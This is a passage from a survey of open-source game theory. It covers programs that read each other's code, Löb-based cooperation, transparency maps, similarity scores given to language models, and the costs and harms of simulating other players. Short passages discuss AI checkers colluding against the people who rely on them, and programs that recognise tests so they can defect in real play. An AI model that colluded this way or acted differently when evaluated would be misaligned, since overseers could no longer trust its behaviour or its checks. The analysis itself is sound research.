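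Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could reason in the same way. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. They could inspect each other's records, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Their policies would make the prediction true, even though the statement wouldn't be a contract. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem whether a formal proof can have this simple structure. People in a company also follow its policies less reliably than a program follows its code.

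### The mirror image of DUPOC

CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it doesn't find one. For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD never defects against a cooperator and so looks friendlier than DUPOC. The argument is the one above with the moves swapped. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

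Critch and colleagues conjectured that if DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, which suggests that they make opposite moves. The difficulty was that the proof system might not treat the two letters alike, so one search might succeed while its mirror image exceeded the length limit.

Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by building a proof system that is exactly symmetric between C and D. Its axioms specify that C and D stand for 0 and 1, but not which is which. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

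DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof of the mirror-image statement, that DUPOC defects. By this symmetry, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, but then DUPOC would have proved something false. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k. With our payoffs, DUPOC earns 5 and CUPOD earns 0.

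Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the proofs' validity doesn't depend on the models' reliability. People still have to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

Proofs about such programs are easy to get wrong by hand. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They state that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, it defects against everyone. If DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this conditional, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem,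 it follows that DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does.

### When a program has to prove that a search failed

DUPOC's opponent may cooperate only because its own search for a proof has failed. To prove that the opponent cooperates, DUPOC then has to prove, within k characters, that a search through all texts of up to k characters finds no such proof. Checking every text would confirm this, but writing out the check would take far more than k characters.

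No method can always provide a short proof that a proof search has failed. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. A short proof that the search failed would give a short proof that the program defects, which the search would have found.

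Some outcomes are still unknown for this reason. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine are tied to an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof must be, within a given proof system, to show that none of the system's proofs up to a certain length ends in a contradiction.

One of the affected designs is PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues introduced in 2014 for agents with unlimited computing power. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against unconditional defectors. This lets it exploit programs that always cooperate, which DUPOC doesn't do. But if the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search fails against a defector. With a limit on proof length, two PrudentBots cooperate if short enough proofs of this kind exist and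 defect otherwise.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a population of eight kinds of program, including DUPOC, CUPOD and the two unconditional programs. Programs met at random, and those that earned more became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. DUPOC often survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which on their own could be exploited by defectors. These results assume that short proofs of failed searches don't exist. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The results also depend on which programs the researchers included.

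### Looking for a consistent answer

We can also treat the regress as a pair of equations and look for a solution. Let a be the probability that A cooperates and b the probability that B does. For two Mirrors, the equations are a = b and b = a, which any pair of equal probabilities satisfies. For two FairBots, they are

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

The only solution is a = b = 1, which is mutual cooperation. The line that makes FairBot halt also determines this outcome, because if FairBot defected in that line instead, the only solution would be mutual defection.

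The same method applies to any two programs if each one's probability of cooperating depends continuously on the other's. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one consistent pair of probabilities. If each program responds less than one for one to changes in the other's probability, there is exactly one such pair, and we can find it by starting with any guess and substituting repeatedly. Each substitution corresponds to one more level of simulation and, for two FairBots, multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ε.

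There may be no solution if an agent's behaviour changes suddenly as its prediction of the other agent changes. Suppose A cooperates if B is more likely to cooperate than to defect, and otherwise defects. B defects if A is more likely to cooperate than to defect, and otherwise cooperates. Every assumption about B then leads to a contradiction. If B probably cooperates, A cooperates, so B defects. If B probably defects, or is equally likely to do either, A defects, so B cooperates.

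If both programs consult a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Wyeth and colleagues use, its random answers restore a solution in which each program cooperates half the time.

The oracle guarantees that a consistent answer exists, but not that it is a good one. If A and B each cooperate when the other probably will, then it is consistent for both to cooperate, for both to defect, or for each to cooperate with probability 1/2. Something outside the programs has to determine which outcome occurs.

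Reflective oracles also deal with a different regress from the one that stops two Mirrors. Wyeth and colleagues' agents observe each other's moves, not each other's code. They treat programs as hypotheses about their opponent and use the oracle to calculate what each hypothesis predicts. If someone rewrote an opponent's program, these agents would notice only after the change affected something they could observe. FairBot and DUPOC instead respond to the program their opponent submitted, before it has made a move.

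### Cost, robustness and what agents must share

| Method | What the agents need | Cost | Effect of rewriting an opponent without changing its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Source code and an agreed text | One comparison of texts | Defection |
| FairBot | Code they can run | 1/ε runs on average | None |
| Cooper and colleagues' programs | Code they can run and, for the full range of outcomes, shared random numbers | Grows as a power of 1/ε if programs store results | None |
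| Joint simulation | A device that can run both agents | 1/(1 − p) rounds on average | None |
| DUPOC | Source code and a proof system | Exponential in k for a simple search | Defection if the new code is too hard to analyse |
| Reflective oracle | A shared oracle | No program can compute it exactly | None |

FairBot needs only to run its opponent, so it works even when its opponent is a large neural network whose workings nobody understands. But FairBot's running time includes its opponent's, which may be long. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network.

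DUPOC's simple search is far too slow to use. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ texts of length 20 alone. Critch and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program tries the texts. If both programs start with the proof of their own cooperation, they finish almost immediately. This works for opponents the programmers expected. Against others, DUPOC would need a good method for finding proofs, and Critch and colleagues leave building one that runs on an ordinary computer as an open problem.

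Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. Suppose FairBot meets DUPOC, and DUPOC's proof system can reason about random numbers. If DUPOC finds a proof that FairBot will cooperate whatever random numbers FairBot draws, DUPOC cooperates. FairBot then either cooperates outright or simulates DUPOC, sees it cooperate and does the same. So a proof of FairBot's cooperation would make that cooperation happen, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DUPOC finds such a proof if k is large enough. CliqueBot, by contrast, defects against both FairBot and DUPOC.

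## How much of an agent has to be visible for reading to matter?

CliqueBot, FairBot and DUPOC all receive their opponent's complete code, but agents usually see much less of each other. For example, a company may be able to query a rival's AI model without seeing its parameters, or may know only that two models belong to the same family. Partial views like these can be enough to support cooperation, and even a complete view can be useless, because a view's usefulness depends on whether an agent can change its move without changing what the other agent sees.

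### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial views with transparency maps. Player i's program receives τᵢ(π₋ᵢ), a probability distribution over the finite set Σ of allowed programs, which depends on the program π₋ᵢ that the opponent submitted. Player i's move is then

run(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ(π₋ᵢ)),

and the two moves determine the payoffs as in the original game.

A constant map gives the original game, and a map that always identifies the submitted program gives an ordinary program game. Every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game can still be played in equilibrium under every map, because the players can submit programs that ignore their input and make the equilibrium moves.

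Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as something a designer can control. They are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where "cooperation" could mean collusion against the people relying on the check.

### Changing the move without changing the signal

A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might have submitted and every belief that program might receive, it can switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

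Suppose a program can see only whether its opponent wears a badge. The players can choose from four programs. Two of them have no badge, and one of these always cooperates while the other always defects. The other two wear a badge. Loyal cooperates with badge wearers and defects against everyone else, and Turncoat does the reverse. With the payoffs used so far, A earns:

| A's program | B always cooperates | B always defects | B is Loyal | B is Turncoat |
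|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Loyal | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Turncoat | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Two Loyals earn 3 each, but A earns 5 by switching to Turncoat, because B's program still detects a badge and cooperates. Two unconditional defectors are the only pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching.

The proof of the theorem uses the same switch. In any pure equilibrium, let x be player i's best reply to the move the opponent's program makes. Player i has a program that looks the same as its current one and plays x. If player i switches to it, the opponent's program receives the same input and makes the same move, so player i earns whatever x earns against that move. This can't be more than player i earned before, because the programs were in equilibrium, so player i's original move was already a best reply. The same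 argument applies to the opponent, so the two moves are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

If we remove Turncoat from the set, only Loyal wears a badge. Two Loyals are then in equilibrium, because the other two programs earn 0 and 1 against Loyal. The programs see as much as before, but now none of them can fake the badge.

The theorem covers only players who pick a program without randomising. The four-program game also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses unconditional defection with probability 12/19, Loyal with probability 5/19 and Turncoat with probability 2/19. Each player then averages about 1.42 points. Switching from Loyal to Turncoat is undetectable but no longer always earns more points, because Turncoat cooperates with unconditional defectors.

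A fifth program that has a badge and always defects would remove this equilibrium. In general, if every program in a Prisoner's Dilemma has a lookalike that always defects, nobody cooperates in any equilibrium. A player whose program cooperates could switch to the lookalike without changing the opponent's behaviour, and defecting earns more whatever the opponent does.

### Counting programs and testing them

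Undetectable deviations require enough programs that look alike. Each group of programs that the opponent can't tell apart must contain at least one program for each possible move. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that

number of different signals × number of moves ≤ number of programs.

In the badge example, 2 × 2 = 4, so four programs are just enough to meet the condition and three are too few. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a group can be large without containing any program that makes the desired move. For example, ten copies of CliqueBot that differ only in their comments all behave alike towards a given opponent that isn't one of them.

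For realistic programs, the bound rarely rules anything out. If programs are 1,000 bits long and signals are 100 bits long, an average of 2⁹⁰⁰ programs share each signal. But a short signal can still be enough, since the one-bit badge supports cooperation if no program that has it can defect against another program that has it.

If B sees only how A's program behaves on a fixed list of test inputs, A can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and however A likes on others. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters this only if the program can't tell the real interaction from a test. They connect this to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

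The FairBot calculation also shows how often A's program can recognise a test before the test stops deterring defection. Suppose B's program secretly tests A's program once, then copies the move A's program made in the test. If A's program recognises the test with probability d and cooperates when it does, B cooperates in those cases whatever A does in the real game, just as FairBot does with probability ε. Defection is therefore unprofitable as long as d is at most one third. If A's program always recognises the test, A can defect in the real game every time and earn 5.

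### Transparency experiments

Duclaux and colleagues also varied transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the same eight programs as in their fully transparent population experiment. Two cooperators earned 2 points each, two defectors earned 0, and a lone defector earned 3 while its opponent lost 1.

Each adapted program receives a belief about which opponent it faces. It works out what it would do against each possible opponent, then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, the caution level. Suppose DUPOC receives a belief that assigns probability 0.6 to another DUPOC, 0.25 to an unconditional cooperator and 0.15 to an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, for a total of 0.85, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9. Unlike the original DUPOC, it can mistakenly cooperate with a defector.

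The beliefs put most weight on programs close to the true opponent. A program at distance d from the true opponent has probability proportional to exp(−d/T), where a lower temperature T gives a sharper belief. One family of maps measured distance by behaviour, counting the opponents in the set against which two programs make different moves. The other family compared the structure of the two programs' source code.

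To compare the families, Duclaux and colleagues defined a transparency level t, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one random draw from the belief would remove, on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so t = 0.48 means a draw removes 1.44 bits on average. They increased t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed all the equilibria at each step. They also repeated their population simulations. The table shows the lowest t at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

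| Caution level α | Distance by behaviour | Distance by source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change was abrupt. With behavioural distance and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but full cooperation had become one too, and every simulated population reached full cooperation.

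These thresholds depend as much on the programs' rule as on the information they receive. The measure t describes a single draw from the belief, but each program receives the entire belief. Under both distances, the most probable program in that belief is always the true opponent, even when t is 0.01. The eight programs therefore produce eight different signals, and since 8 × 2 is more than 8, the players have no undetectable deviations at any level above zero. A program that took the most probable entry to be its opponent could behave like CliqueBot at t = 0.01. The programs in the experiment defect at that level because they add up probabilities instead.

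Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative map always supports at least as much cooperation. More transparency helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes their inputs and so may change what they do. Their results show that cooperation doesn't always increase with t. With behavioural distance and α = 0.8, partly cooperative equilibria existed between t = 0.13 and 0.15, where the simulated populations cycled without settling and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation. Above that range, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome until full cooperation became possible at t = 0.48.

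The main results also assume that there are no short proofs that a proof search has failed. Under the opposite assumption, at high caution levels, even full cooperation can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further.

### Players who expect to be seen through

People can't read each other's code, but they may still expect their intentions to show. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm r, and being sued costs it p, which is larger. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both firms sue if their intentions stay hidden. But each firm discusses its decision with its board, and believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. If a firm expects the other not to sue unless there is a leak, it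 does better by not suing when εp is greater than r. If r is 1 and p is 20, any leak probability above 5% is enough.

The required leak probability is the gain from an unnoticed defection divided by the loss from being noticed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, an unnoticed defector earns 5 instead of 3 and a noticed one earns 1 instead of 5, so the leak probability must be at least 2/4, or one half.

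Halpern and Pass describe what each player believes would happen if it changed its strategy. Standard game theory assumes that the other players' strategies would stay the same, but a translucent player may believe that they would change. Halpern and Pass also considered modelling the leaks as moves in a larger game, but each response to a leak could itself leak, so strategies would have to cover an endless series of leaks and responses.

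Halpern and Pass then ask which strategies are possible if all players are rational, each believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on. They prove that the possible strategies are exactly those that remain after repeatedly deleting minimax dominated strategies, including any that become dominated after earlier deletions. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. This condition is harder to meet than ordinary dominance, by which defection dominates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

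Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it can earn 3, while defection can earn as little as 1. In other games, the procedure eliminates almost every option. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the larger one gets an extra half point. Naming 1 earns at most 1, while naming any other number earns at least 1.5, so players can delete 1. Then naming 2 earns at most 2, while naming any higher number earns at least 2.5, so players can delete 2 as well. Repeating this step leaves only 100.

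The theorem allows cooperation but doesn't predict it, since it puts few limits on what players believe about how others would respond. It also doesn't require anyone to be readable. A firm whose boardroom never leaks will still cooperate if it wrongly fears a leak. This makes translucency a possible explanation of human behaviour. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses it to account for many of the patterns in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and other social dilemmas in experiments.

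### Leaks of a whole strategy

A leak can matter at much lower probabilities if it reveals a whole strategy for a repeated game. Suppose A and B both plan to defect in every round, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that B learns A's strategy before play begins and can respond to it. A could switch to a strategy of defecting in the first round, then playing grim trigger if B cooperated in that round and defecting forever otherwise.

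If the strategy doesn't leak, B defects in the first round and play continues as before, so A loses nothing. If it does leak, B can give up one point by cooperating in the first round and earn 3 instead of 1 in each later round, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least one half. A then earns 5 in the first round and 3 in each later round. The switch therefore raises A's average payoff for any positive leak probability, and permanent mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The same leak wouldn't help in a one-shot game, because B would respond to any move by defecting.

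### Paying for a look

If reading costs money, an agent may choose not to do it, and the other agent can anticipate this. In the earlier trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it and either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1 can also pay $0.30 to see which player 2 plans to do. Player 1 would have no reason to pay if player 2 were certain to return the money, but player 2 would keep all $6 if player 1 never looked.

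Without the option to look, player 1 keeps the $3 and player 2 gets nothing. With it, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 plans to return the money 90% of the time, and player 1 looks two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without looking. On average, player 1 earns $3.60 and player 2 earns $2, so both benefit even though player 2 sometimes cheats. If a look costs more than $0.75, player 1 never looks and the benefit disappears.

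A less reliable look still helps. If it is wrong one time in ten, player 2 plans to return the money about 86% of the time, and the players earn about $3.43 and $1.85. If it is wrong more than a quarter of the time, player 2 does better by keeping the money whenever there is any chance of receiving it, so player 1 has no reason to look.

### A single number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that see only one number, which measures how different their policies are. Designers submit the policies, as in a program game, and each policy receives the number before it moves.

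In the main example, each designer chooses a threshold θ, and their policy cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ. The perceived difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If designer 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount δ, its policy defects with probability 2δ, partly because the threshold is lower and partly because the policies are now less similar. The other policy defects with probability δ.

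Whether designer 1 gains by lowering its threshold depends on the payoff for defecting alone. Oesterheld and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which this payoff is 4. Designer 1 then gets 3 − δ by lowering its threshold, so both thresholds at 1 are an equilibrium. With the payoff of 5 used so far, designer 1 gets 3 + δ − 2δ², so lowering the threshold raises its payoff, for example to 3.125 at δ = ¼.

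Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. For every individually rational outcome, some measure of difference supports that outcome in equilibrium, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. The proof fits the measure to the outcome by setting it to 0 if the opponent submitted the prescribed policy and 1 otherwise. Whoever supplies the number therefore makes the comparison that CliqueBot makes itself. A measure could also encode the opponent's entire policy in the digits of one number, so a single number can carry a lot of information.

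A more natural measure narrows the possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' moves. They assume that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little when it is high. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. This rules out the unequal divisions that ordinary program games allow. The theorem covers the version where a lone defector earns 4, but not the one where it earns 5, because the payoffs in the second version aren't sums of this kind.

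Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way, in a version of the dilemma where a policy can cooperate to any degree. Full mutual cooperation earned −1 and full mutual defection −5. When two randomly initialized networks took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. The researchers then pretrained networks to do well against both copies of themselves and random policies. These networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. They cooperated almost fully after pretraining but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other.

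Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine large language models similarity scores in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never cooperated at higher scores.

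Kundu and colleagues formalize this reasoning by defining an equilibrium for agents with similarity b. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. This is Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 both agents must choose the strategy that is best if both use it. With the payoffs used so far, full cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least two thirds, and full defection is one only if b is at most one quarter.

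The score in this experiment's prompt stays the same whatever the model does, whereas in Oesterheld and colleagues' model, a designer who submits a less cooperative policy changes the number that the other policy sees. Because the score here is fixed, a causal decision theorist would defect at every score. The models that cooperate treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar model will choose, and their cooperation doesn't depend on anyone reading their policy.

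### Code that an agent shows but does not run

Program games assume that the code the opponent reads is the code that plays. If a player can show one program and run another, the opponent's input depends only on the program shown. The player can then show any program while running one that always defects, and this deviation is undetectable however much code the player shows, so nobody cooperates in any equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two players who show each other CliqueBot but can run any program are in effect playing the original game without code reading.

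Checking that the running file matches the disclosed one is not enough, because the same code may behave differently on another machine, or with a different memory or random seed. A player might also replace the program after the inspection or override its output. A verifier would have to establish that the disclosed program, running on known inputs, determines the player's actual move, and that nobody can change this between the inspection and the move. The player must also not control the checking equipment.

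The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it exposes a swapped program with probability v, and that the opponent's program defects when this happens. Swapping CliqueBot for an unconditional defector earns 5 − 4v, so the swap gains nothing if v is at least one half, the same threshold as for a leaked decision. The opponent has to learn of the failed check before it moves, unless someone can punish the swap afterwards.

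Similarity scores need verification too. Kundu and colleagues computed some of their scores by comparing models' answers on standard tests, such as moral dilemmas and science questions. A developer could train a model to match another model's answers on such a test but defect when the two interact. The score would accurately measure their similarity on the test, but not in the interaction. Kundu and colleagues found that the choice of test hardly affected how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise.

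Practical uses of full transparency are still hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues considered it rare in the real world and knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose neural networks to read each other in full. At least one network would have to take in at least as many parameters as it has, but successful networks are usually much larger than their inputs. More recently, Kundu and colleagues ranked similarity scores among the three best mechanisms they compared for getting language models to cooperate, but found that the scores' reliability depends heavily on how they are produced and interpreted.

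Duclaux and colleagues likewise say that much work remains before their theory applies to large neural networks. They expect mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour) to help, because it might identify the parts of a network that let another agent predict what the network will do.

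## Can reading others, or being readable, make an agent worse off?

In a POMDP, free information never lowers the value of the best policy. An agent that gains an extra observation can still follow its old policy and ignore the observation, so its best policy can't be worth less than before. For a single decision,

Σₒ Pr(o) · maxₐ E[R | a, o] ≥ maxₐ E[R | a].

On the left, the agent picks the best action after each observation o, while on the right it has to pick one action for all observations.

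In the tiger game, an agent with one move left and no idea where the tiger is does best by listening, which scores −1, because opening a door scores −45 on average. Suppose it first hears a growl, without using its move or losing points, and the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the door away from the growl then scores −6.5 on average, so the agent still listens and the growl doesn't improve its score. A growl that is right 95% of the time raises the best average score to 4.5, and one that is always right raises it to 10.

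This argument assumes that listening doesn't affect where the tiger is. If the hidden fact is another agent's choice, that agent may choose differently once it knows someone can read it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) defines the value of simulating another player as the left side of the inequality minus the right, with the other player's strategy held fixed. This value is never negative, but it leaves out any change in that strategy.

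### A driver who sees the other's move

Suppose the two drivers in Chicken have these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.67 on average.

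Suppose B follows the third equilibrium and A can secretly foresee B's move. A goes straight when B swerves and swerves when B goes straight, which raises its average payoff to 3.33. But if B knows about A's foresight, B can predict A's response. B would earn 2 by swerving, because A would then go straight, and 4 by going straight, because A would then swerve. So B goes straight and A earns 2, the lowest of its three equilibrium payoffs.

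Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, shows that omniscience can hurt the player who has it, and calls this the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 different games in which two players with two moves each rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, if one player is omniscient and the other knows it, the other is guaranteed their best outcome and the omniscient player gets an inferior one. In two more, omniscience prevents the players from reaching an outcome both would prefer. Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?*, uses such games to ask whether people could recognise a superior being from how it plays. Often they couldn't, because it would do no better than an ordinary player.

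Whether foresight hurts A depends on what would have happened without it. In the earlier intersection game, a car known to foresee the other's move yields and earns 1. That is better than the average of about 0.15 each car earns when both randomise in equilibrium, but worse than the 2 it would earn as the only car to rush.

Brams proposes letting the players move and countermove after their initial choices, which can remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. But he also describes a second paradox, which can arise in six games, where such moves may not help. A commenter in the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that an omniscient player should either refuse to play Chicken or change the game's payoffs. A could also give up its foresight, but B would have to see that A had done so. Even then, they would be playing the original game, where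 A may still get 2.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík and colleagues study games in which a player can give up some payoff to read the other, as in the earlier trust game with the same option. They take an ordinary two-player game and give player 1 one more action, which is to simulate player 2. If player 1 does this, it loses c from its payoff, learns the move player 2 will actually make, and plays a best response to it. Player 2 can't tell whether player 1 has simulated it.

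In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can entrust them to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble gains $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would defect too often for Alice to trust it, so she declines and both earn nothing.

Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to have a programmer simulate the assistant, Bobble. If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice earns an average of 25 − 125d, in thousands of dollars, by trusting it blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 by simulating it. These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, and 150 by defecting if Alice trusts it blindly, so it is indifferent between the two when she trusts it blindly one time in six. In equilibrium, she does so and simulates it the other five times in six.

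| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns on average | Bobble earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Too often for Alice to trust it | Never | $0 | $0 |

In this equilibrium, reducing the payoff Alice gives up to simulate Bobble changes how often Bobble defects. It doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include that loss.

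Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can help both players when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in player 2. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if player 2 could publicly commit to a move. Then, except in some games with ties, the simulation game has an equilibrium that is better for both than any original one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it. When simulation costs $7,000, there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time and Alice walks away without simulating.

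### Games in which simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, simulation can't benefit the player being simulated, because one player's gain is the other's loss. It can also hurt the player who simulates, as in this game:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 always does better by playing left, so player 1 plays down and earns 2. If player 1 is sure to simulate, player 1 will answer left with down and right with up. Player 2 then earns 1 from left and 2 from right, so player 2 chooses right and player 1 earns only 1. When simulation is free and optional, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone pays player 1 to simulate, only the equilibrium that is worse for player 1 remains.

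Simulation can make both players worse off if their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose player 1 invites player 2 to start a business that earns them 100 each, and player 2 protects the profits with a four-letter password. Stealing the money would give player 1 200 and leave player 2 with −10. Player 1 doesn't try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail, with a payoff of −999. But if simulating player 2 costs less than 100, player 1 can profit by using the simulation to learn the password and steal the money. Player 2 foresees this and declines the invitation, so both earn nothing.

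Making simulation too expensive to use would solve that problem, but it would also remove the benefit in the trust game. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two problems in one example. Bob can offer Alice either the joint business or a number-guessing game that she is almost certain to lose unless she simulates him. If simulation is impossible, Alice walks away because Bob would offer the guessing game. If simulation is free, Bob walks away because Alice would win the guessing game and steal from the business. At a cost of 101, simulating Bob just to steal isn't worthwhile for Alice, but he offers the guessing game only very rarely because she might simulate him. Alice then earns close to 100 and Bob more than 70.

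Someone who controls the cost could therefore choose it to suit the game, though Kovařík and colleagues leave open how to find the right value. In general, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one, so no known method is fast for all large games. But if the payoffs have no special structure and the cost is low, finding all the equilibria takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

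### Who can respond to whom

In these examples, who can respond to whose decision matters more than who acts first. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an essay based on a theory that builds complex games from simpler ones, uses "strategic time" for the order set by who can respond to whom. A's and B's decisions can be related in four ways: neither depends on the other, B's can depend on A's, A's can depend on B's, or each can depend on the other. The omniscient driver's decision can depend on the other driver's, so it comes later in strategic time even if both turn their wheels at the same moment.

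Programs that read each other's code are an example of the fourth relation, which the essay calls a loop. The theory's usual diagrams can't represent loops, so the essay proposes adding a component that searches for outcomes consistent with both programs.

In Chicken, the outcome can change when each program reads the other. Suppose a program goes straight if it can prove that the other program swerves, and otherwise swerves. The essay calls a program with this structure ContrarianBot. When it meets a copy of itself, neither can prove that the other swerves, because finding a proof would make both go straight. Both therefore swerve and earn 3, rather than one having to give way to the other.

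But a designer can still do better by submitting a program that always goes straight. ContrarianBot finds no proof that this program swerves, so it swerves and earns 2, while the program that goes straight earns 4. So even when programs can read each other, one can still gain by ignoring what it reads.

A loop can also have several consistent outcomes. The essay suggests giving the search component a ranked list of acceptable outputs, because a component that only predicts might settle on mutual defection even when mutual cooperation is equally consistent. In Chicken, however, each driver most wants the other to swerve, so two programs with such lists may search for different outcomes.

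### Threats and the race to commit

The paradox of omniscience arises only if the reader always makes a best response. Kovařík and colleagues also assume this, and acknowledge that it limits their results. A reader can escape the paradox by committing to a response that would hurt both players. As Bastianello and Ismail recount, Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a player can benefit from such a threat if it commits itself to a conditional choice.

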